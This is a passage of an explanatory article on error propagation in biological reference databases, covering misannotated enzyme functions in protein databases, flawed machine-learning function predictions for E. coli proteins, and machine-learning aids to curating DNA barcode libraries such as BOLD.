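In 2009, Schnoes and colleagues measured error rates in four protein databases for 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose functions were well known from experiments. Swiss-Prot had almost no errors for most of the families. In TrEMBL and the two other large databases, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six groups to which the families belong. For ten families, more than 80% of the entries in at least one database were wrong. The six groups contain similar enzymes that have different functions, so their error rates are probably higher than those for proteins in general. Most of the errors assigned a more specific function than the evidence supported, much as iNaturalist users sometimes name a species when the photograph is only enough to identify the genus.

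In 2021, Rembeza and Engqvist tested 122 representative sequences from one class of enzymes, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases, in the laboratory to see whether they had the function listed in the database. From the results and the structure of the sequences, they inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in the class were listed with the wrong function, and that the problem had grown over time. They also compared the sequences in all the other enzyme classes with tested members of the same class. Nearly 18% had no similarity to any tested member. Those annotations could still be correct, but there is little reason to believe them.

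Newer software learns patterns from many annotated proteins instead of copying from the closest match. In 2023, a team trained such a model and predicted functions for more than 450 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* that had none on record. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions for uncharacterized proteins*, checked the predictions one at a time and found that 135 were already in UniProt, so they were not new. Another 148 repeated the same very specific functions, some up to 12 times, which is implausible in a single bacterium. The model also predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce.

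The model's developers had confirmed three of the predictions in the laboratory, but de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues disputed one of them, for a protein called YciO. Earlier experiments had shown that YciO could not replace the enzyme whose function the model had assigned to it, and its measured activity was more than 10,000 times weaker than that enzyme's. Human curators avoid such mistakes by considering what else the organism does, just as a bird expert considers range and season.

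UniProt attaches evidence codes to its annotations, a safeguard that most shared wildlife records lack. The codes show whether each annotation comes from a laboratory experiment, similarity to another protein, or an automatic rule. Users can keep only the experimental annotations, or train a model on them alone. The codes do not correct errors, but they let users trace a copied function and leave it out.

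### DNA barcodes

Ecologists often turn to DNA when they can't identify an organism from a photograph. A DNA barcode is a short stretch of a standard gene, which software compares with a library of sequences from named specimens. The largest library for animals, BOLD, had more than 27 million barcodes in August 2026. Researchers also use such libraries to identify the fish living in a bay from the DNA in a water sample. A wrong name in the library can therefore cause the same error in many separate studies.

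BOLD groups similar sequences into clusters, and ideally each cluster corresponds to one species. In *Exploring Machine Learning for the Curation of DNA Barcode Reference Libraries*, Fontes, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) collected 83,473 records of marine fish, mainly from the eastern Atlantic. Of these, 52,207 were in clusters with more than one species name, including one cluster that contained eight species of tuna. Some of the conflicts were harmless, such as two names for the same fish. Others came from misidentified specimens or from species that the barcode gene cannot separate.

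The team sorted all 52,207 records by hand into "supported" and "inconclusive". For each record, they considered how much of its cluster had the same name, how many people had identified the fish with that name and how many institutions held the specimens. In one cluster, 411 records from 13 identifiers were labelled Atlantic mackerel, and two with no named identifier were labelled chub mackerel. The team marked the 411 as supported and the two as inconclusive.

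They then tested how well software could reproduce these decisions. A simple rule, which accepted any name that made up at least 80% of its cluster, matched the team's decisions on 90.9% of records. Logistic regression, which combines several clues into one probability, matched 92.1%, and two more complex machine-learning models did slightly worse than logistic regression. The team had divided the data into ten parts, and agreement ranged from 83% to 98% across them.

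With logistic regression, curators could set aside about 26,500 records as supported and concentrate on the other 25,700. But the 26,500 would include about 2,700 that the team had marked as inconclusive. Fontes and colleagues therefore recommend using the models to choose which records people should inspect first, with people still deciding the difficult cases.

All three models wrongly rejected 46 records that the team accepted as Sloane's viperfish, a deep-sea fish. These records had the full species name and came from 15 identifiers. The models rejected them because the same cluster held 85 records with provisional names, made up of the genus and a code, which made the species look like a minority.

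The 92% figure measures agreement with the team's judgement, which drew on largely the same clues as the models. Neither the team nor the models re-examined the fish. A large majority is good evidence if many people identified their specimens independently, but it is much weaker evidence if they took the name from the library.

*Identification of BOLD engine deficiencies and suggestions for improvement* (2025) found that 61.7% of the published and private sequences with a species name in *Tachina*, a genus of parasitic flies, had been named from the barcode alone. Such a record adds to the majority in its cluster without adding new evidence about the fly. Curators could give more weight to records where somebody had examined the specimen, but only if the library shows which ones they are. Three of the 376 published *Tachina* records with a species name included this information.
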